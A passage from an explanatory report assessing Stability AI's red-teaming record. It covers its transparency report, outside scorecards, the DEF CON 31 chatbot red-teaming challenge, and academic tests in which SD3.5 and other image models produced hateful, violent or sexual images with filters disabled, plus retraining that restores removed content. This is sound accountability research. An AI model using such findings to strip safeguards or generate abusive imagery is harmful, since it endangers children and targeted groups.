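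Retraining is the biggest problem because users can put back the adult content that a model with open weights would need to produce CSAM. The April 2024 principles acknowledge that offenders have built models to produce CSAM, in some cases of particular children. Stability AI also expects people to retrain its models, usually for harmless reasons such as teaching them a new style, and the SD3.5 Large card links to a guide to doing so. Testing for CSAM directly wouldn't solve this, because the result would still apply only to the original weights. A more useful test would measure how much retraining makes a model fail the proxy test. Neither the cards nor the transparency report mentions such a measurement.

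### The record since April 2025

The transparency report's figures stop in April 2025. The company's later releases include Stable Audio Open Small, Stable Audio 2.5 and Stable Audio 3.0, and it has published no red-teaming figures for any of them.

Stability AI has become more involved in the industry's work on child safety. Kim (2026), in *Stability AI Joins Tech Coalition to Combat Child Exploitation*, dates the announcement of its full membership to 11 February 2026, though Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* lists it among the companies that joined in 2025. It had previously taken part in Pathways, the coalition's free programme for non-members, which Patricia Wood, the company's head of integrity operations, credited with helping it prepare its first transparency report. Stability AI described membership as a sign of the "maturity" of its safety programme. But membership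 isn't evidence of red-teaming, since only 25 of the 57 members in the coalition's 2025 survey reported using it. Many of the others run websites or apps and may have no model to test.

Stability AI promised annual transparency reports starting in 2025, so a second was due in 2026, but none can be found. In November 2026, its safety page still referred to "our annual Transparency Report" without naming a new edition. Even if a second report had come out on time, one covering April to April, like the first, would have ended shortly before the release of Stable Audio 3.0 on 20 May.

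## What have outside assessments found?

Outsiders who scored Stability AI's disclosures rated the company below average. Others tried to make its released image models produce harmful images, and often succeeded when they switched the filters off. None of these assessments checked the results of the company's own tests.

### The scorecard on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues published the most direct check against the pledge in August 2025. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. Two scorers rated every company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. For Stability AI, they scored SD3.5.

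Stability AI met 11 of the 30 indicators, or 36.7%, against a mean of 53.3%. Adobe and Inflection got the same score, and only Apple scored lower. The September signatories averaged 44.6%, compared with 69.0% for the companies that joined in July 2023.

On red-teaming alone, Stability AI was about average, because most companies did badly. It met one indicator of three:

- Internal red-teaming: not met. The model card mentions red-teaming but doesn't distinguish the work of staff from that of outsiders.
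- External red-teaming: met, because the company took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023.
- Coverage of risks: not met, because the scorers found no relevant evidence.

Stability AI mentioned "internal and external" red-teaming in the SD3 Medium card but dropped the phrase from the SD3.5 Large card. Restoring it probably wouldn't have earned the first point, because Wang and colleagues also required internal tests to cover misuse, societal risks and national security. The harms listed in the SD3 Medium card don't include bias or anything related to national security.

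Stability AI met four of the seven indicators for public reporting. It got credit for describing its models' capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses, but not for reporting safety evaluations, societal risks or the results of adversarial testing. Most of what it reported is information customers need anyway. All 16 companies met the indicator on capabilities, for example.

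### What did the DEF CON challenge test?

The one red-teaming point depends on an event at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas on 10–13 August 2023, about a month before Stability AI joined the pledge. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers. They attempted 21 challenges, such as getting a model to invent a landmark or to assert that some groups of people are worth less than others. All the models were large language models, which produce text.

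Stability AI also entered a language model. The company called it "our best model" in *Stable Chat, research preview and participation in DEF CON AI Village* (2023) and said it had been released on 21 July. This was probably Stable Beluga 2 (first called FreeWilly), a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 that the company described in *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023).

Wang and colleagues gave SD3.5, an image model, a point for a test of a text model that was already public. The test took place before the pledge and 14 months before SD3.5 came out. The test is no evidence about Stability AI's image models or its conduct after September 2023.

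The DEF CON 31 red-teaming challenge provides little evidence even about Stability AI's text model. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported that 2,702 conversations, or 15.5%, got a model to break its rules or reveal information it shouldn't, but that figure combines all eight models. The data didn't label outputs by vendor, according to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, so the rates for individual models could have been very different.

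The point has some merit, since the organisers were independent and the participants were trying to break the models. Writing for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) said in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the event aligned with the voluntary commitments, which include external testing. When Stability AI joined a US government consortium on AI safety, it listed the event beside the pledge as an example of its safety work.

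Stability AI's red-teaming point is hard to justify, because the commitment covers major releases of new models and Wang and colleagues' own rule was to score model-specific indicators on each company's flagship model. Without that point, Stability AI would have met 10 indicators, or 33.3%, and none on red-teaming.

Stability AI had used an outside tester on an image model before it signed the pledge. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* mentions that Stella Biderman, a researcher at EleutherAI, red-teamed the initial release of Stable Diffusion for the company. Because that work predates both SDXL and the pledge, it can't replace the DEF CON event as evidence that the company kept its promise.

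### Was the scoring too strict elsewhere?

To meet the indicator on coverage, a company had to red-team for every risk area on the pledge's list, including weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. Stability AI would have had to test whether an image generator can copy itself. But Stability AI and the other September signatories had promised to cover these areas only "where relevant", a qualifier missing from the text that Wang and colleagues used.

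They were more lenient about other promises that didn't fit a company's products. Companies whose flagship models don't produce images or sound automatically received the points for watermarking. Scoring red-teaming the same way would excuse Stability AI from most of the list, but not from testing for bias. The company would probably still not have earned the point, because the SD3.5 model card mentions tests for "certain harms" without naming bias.

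The cut-off date also matters because Stability AI published its transparency report in 2025. The table applies Wang and colleagues' criteria to that report. The last column is an interpretation, not their finding.

| Indicator | Score at end of 2024 | With the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Not met | Probably still not met: the company mentions internal testers, but its figures concern child safety, not societal risks or national security |
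| External red-teaming | Met | Met, on better grounds: a British police unit tested SD3 |
| Coverage of risks | Not met | Still not met, even if only bias counts as relevant |
| Safety evaluations reported | Not met | Probably met: the criterion gives child safety as an example of a severe risk |
| Societal risks reported | Not met | Probably still not met |
| Adversarial test results reported | Not met | Arguable: the company gives a result, but almost no detail |
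| Trust and safety team empowered | Not met | Arguable: an Integrity team tests models before release, but its power to stop a release is unclear |

The adversarial testing indicator is the most borderline. Wang and colleagues didn't give Amazon this point because it reported red-teaming its models but not what it found. Stability AI did report a finding, the 0% for CSAM. The criterion doesn't require the number of prompts or a pass mark, so a scorer could reasonably award the point even though an outsider can't interpret the figure.

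On this reading, the total rises to between 12 and 14 indicators, or 40.0% to 46.7%. That is still below the 2024 mean, and the other companies have had the same extra time to publish. The transparency report improves the company's disclosure score, mostly through child safety, but does not change its record on bias.

### Did Thorn verify the transparency report?

Thorn publishes progress reports on the companies that joined its April 2024 commitments on child safety. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the edition covering April 2024 to April 2025, explains that companies could answer a survey or point to a report they had already published. Stability AI is one of five companies listed with a link to their own reports, so its listing does not by itself confirm that it has done what it promised.

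Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn "has not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" either kind of information. Companies that answered the survey could have Thorn analyse the gap between their promises and their actions, but that analysis also relied on what the companies told Thorn. The listing confirms that Stability AI published a transparency report, but adds no evidence that the 0% is right or that the tests behind it were sound.

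### Tests of the models

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Stable Diffusion "High" risk overall in August 2024. According to its *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), reviewers repeatedly got images that reinforced stereotypes about race and gender, even when they told the model to avoid bias. Prompts for women professionals also produced sexualised pictures.

This review is hard to use as evidence about a particular model, because the reviewers don't name the version they tested. They mention a July 2023 update meant to block some of the worst content. SDXL 1.0 came out that month, so they may have tested SDXL rather than SD3 Medium, which had been out for less than two months. Stability AI gave them no information, so they relied on public sources and their own tests.

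Academic studies name the models and give rates. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested SDXL, SD3.5, the rival open model FLUX.1-dev and two models that community members had fine-tuned (trained further on images they chose). They switched off external filters, sent prompts that asked for harmful content and had people rate 1,500 of the images. This is the right way to test open weights, but it doesn't measure the safety of Stability AI's API.

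SD3.5 produced unsafe images for 70.0% of the hate-speech prompts, compared with 46.0% across all five models. If the researchers divided the rated images evenly among models and categories, the SD3.5 figure comes from about 60 images and has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. The bottom of that range, about 58%, would still be above the overall rate.

However, raters found only 1.7% of SD3.5's harmful images clearly realistic, compared with 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's. This makes SD3.5 a poor tool for faking news photographs. The lack of realism matters less for hateful images, which can do harm without looking real.

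*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared SD3.5 Large and Large Turbo with five multimodal language models, which combine language understanding and image generation in one system. With external safeguards off, the researchers generated ten images per model for each of 1,184 prompts, or 82,880 images in total, and used software to label them safe or unsafe. On 30 long, descriptive prompts, the software labelled 28.0% of the images from SD3.5 Large and 20.0% of those from Large Turbo unsafe, compared with 30.0% to 61.3% for the other models.

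Part of the explanation is that the SD3.5 models often failed to produce a usable picture. In a separate check with 50 prompts from the online forum 4chan, 80.0% of SD3.5 Large's images and 66.0% of Large Turbo's were garbled. The software labelled 99.4% of the garbled images from all the models as safe, so a model that garbles 80% of its pictures can hardly score above 20% on such a test, even if all the rest are harmful.

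When Leng and colleagues replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, SD3.5 Large still garbled 75.5% of its images, so the garbling doesn't seem to be a safeguard. They concluded that the cause was the models' poor prompt comprehension. Some people have speculated that safety training made SD3 Medium distort anything resembling nudity. The test found no sign of a similar effect in SD3.5 Large, but that is a different model, and its garbled images are a different fault from SD3 Medium's tangled limbs.

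The problem was more obvious when the researchers translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese. Both SD3.5 models then scored zero for unsafe images because they couldn't follow the instructions, so the score alone would make them look perfectly safe.

A third study, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), found a much smaller difference between SD3.5 Large and Janus-Pro-7B, a multimodal model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On I2P, a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the average rate of harmful output was 39.9% for SD3.5 Large and 43.7% for Janus-Pro-7B. Leng and colleagues had put SD3.5 Large more than 33 points below Janus Pro on their long prompts. The results depend so heavily on the prompts and on how researchers judge the images that no single number can show how safe SD3.5 is.

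Janus-Pro did much worse than SD3.5 Large on sexual content, with a rate of 74.0%, but slightly better on hate, harassment, shocking images and self-harm. One would expect this if Stability AI filtered explicit images out of its training data but did less about violence and hate. The company has described a filter for sexual content in detail but hasn't described one for the other categories.

None of these results proves that Stability AI skipped its red-teaming, because the pledge allowed a company to find a weakness, report it and release the model anyway. But they do cast doubt on how much the testing achieved. Stability AI wrote that it had evaluated SD3 Medium for extreme violence and gore. If it ran the same tests on SD3.5, the capability remained afterwards, since Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that all five models they tested, including SD3.5, could produce a lot of violent content.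 The company may have set its threshold at more extreme images than the researchers did, but it hasn't published its threshold.

### Harm from released models and from modified ones

Giakoumoglou and colleagues report that 89.2% of gore prompts and 47.6% of sexual prompts produced harmful content. These averages don't describe Stability AI's models alone, because they include the two community models, which were especially prone to producing sexual content. Violence and stereotypes were common in every model, so the original developers can't attribute them mainly to what users did later.

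In cases of child sexual abuse material, it is harder to tell whether offenders used a model's original weights or a modified version. Common Sense Media reports that offenders have used Stable Diffusion to make realistic abuse images, sometimes many thousands each, and that some of the images were sold online, but it doesn't specify which versions they used. One of the press investigations it cites, by the BBC, is from June 2023, before SDXL 1.0 was released, so it can't be evidence about SDXL, SD3 or SD3.5.

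Common Sense Media also points out that people can remove the protections from newer versions or keep using older ones. No test of SD3.5 could have prevented misuse of older models already on people's computers, but Stability AI could have tested SD3.5 itself for misuse through retraining before releasing it.
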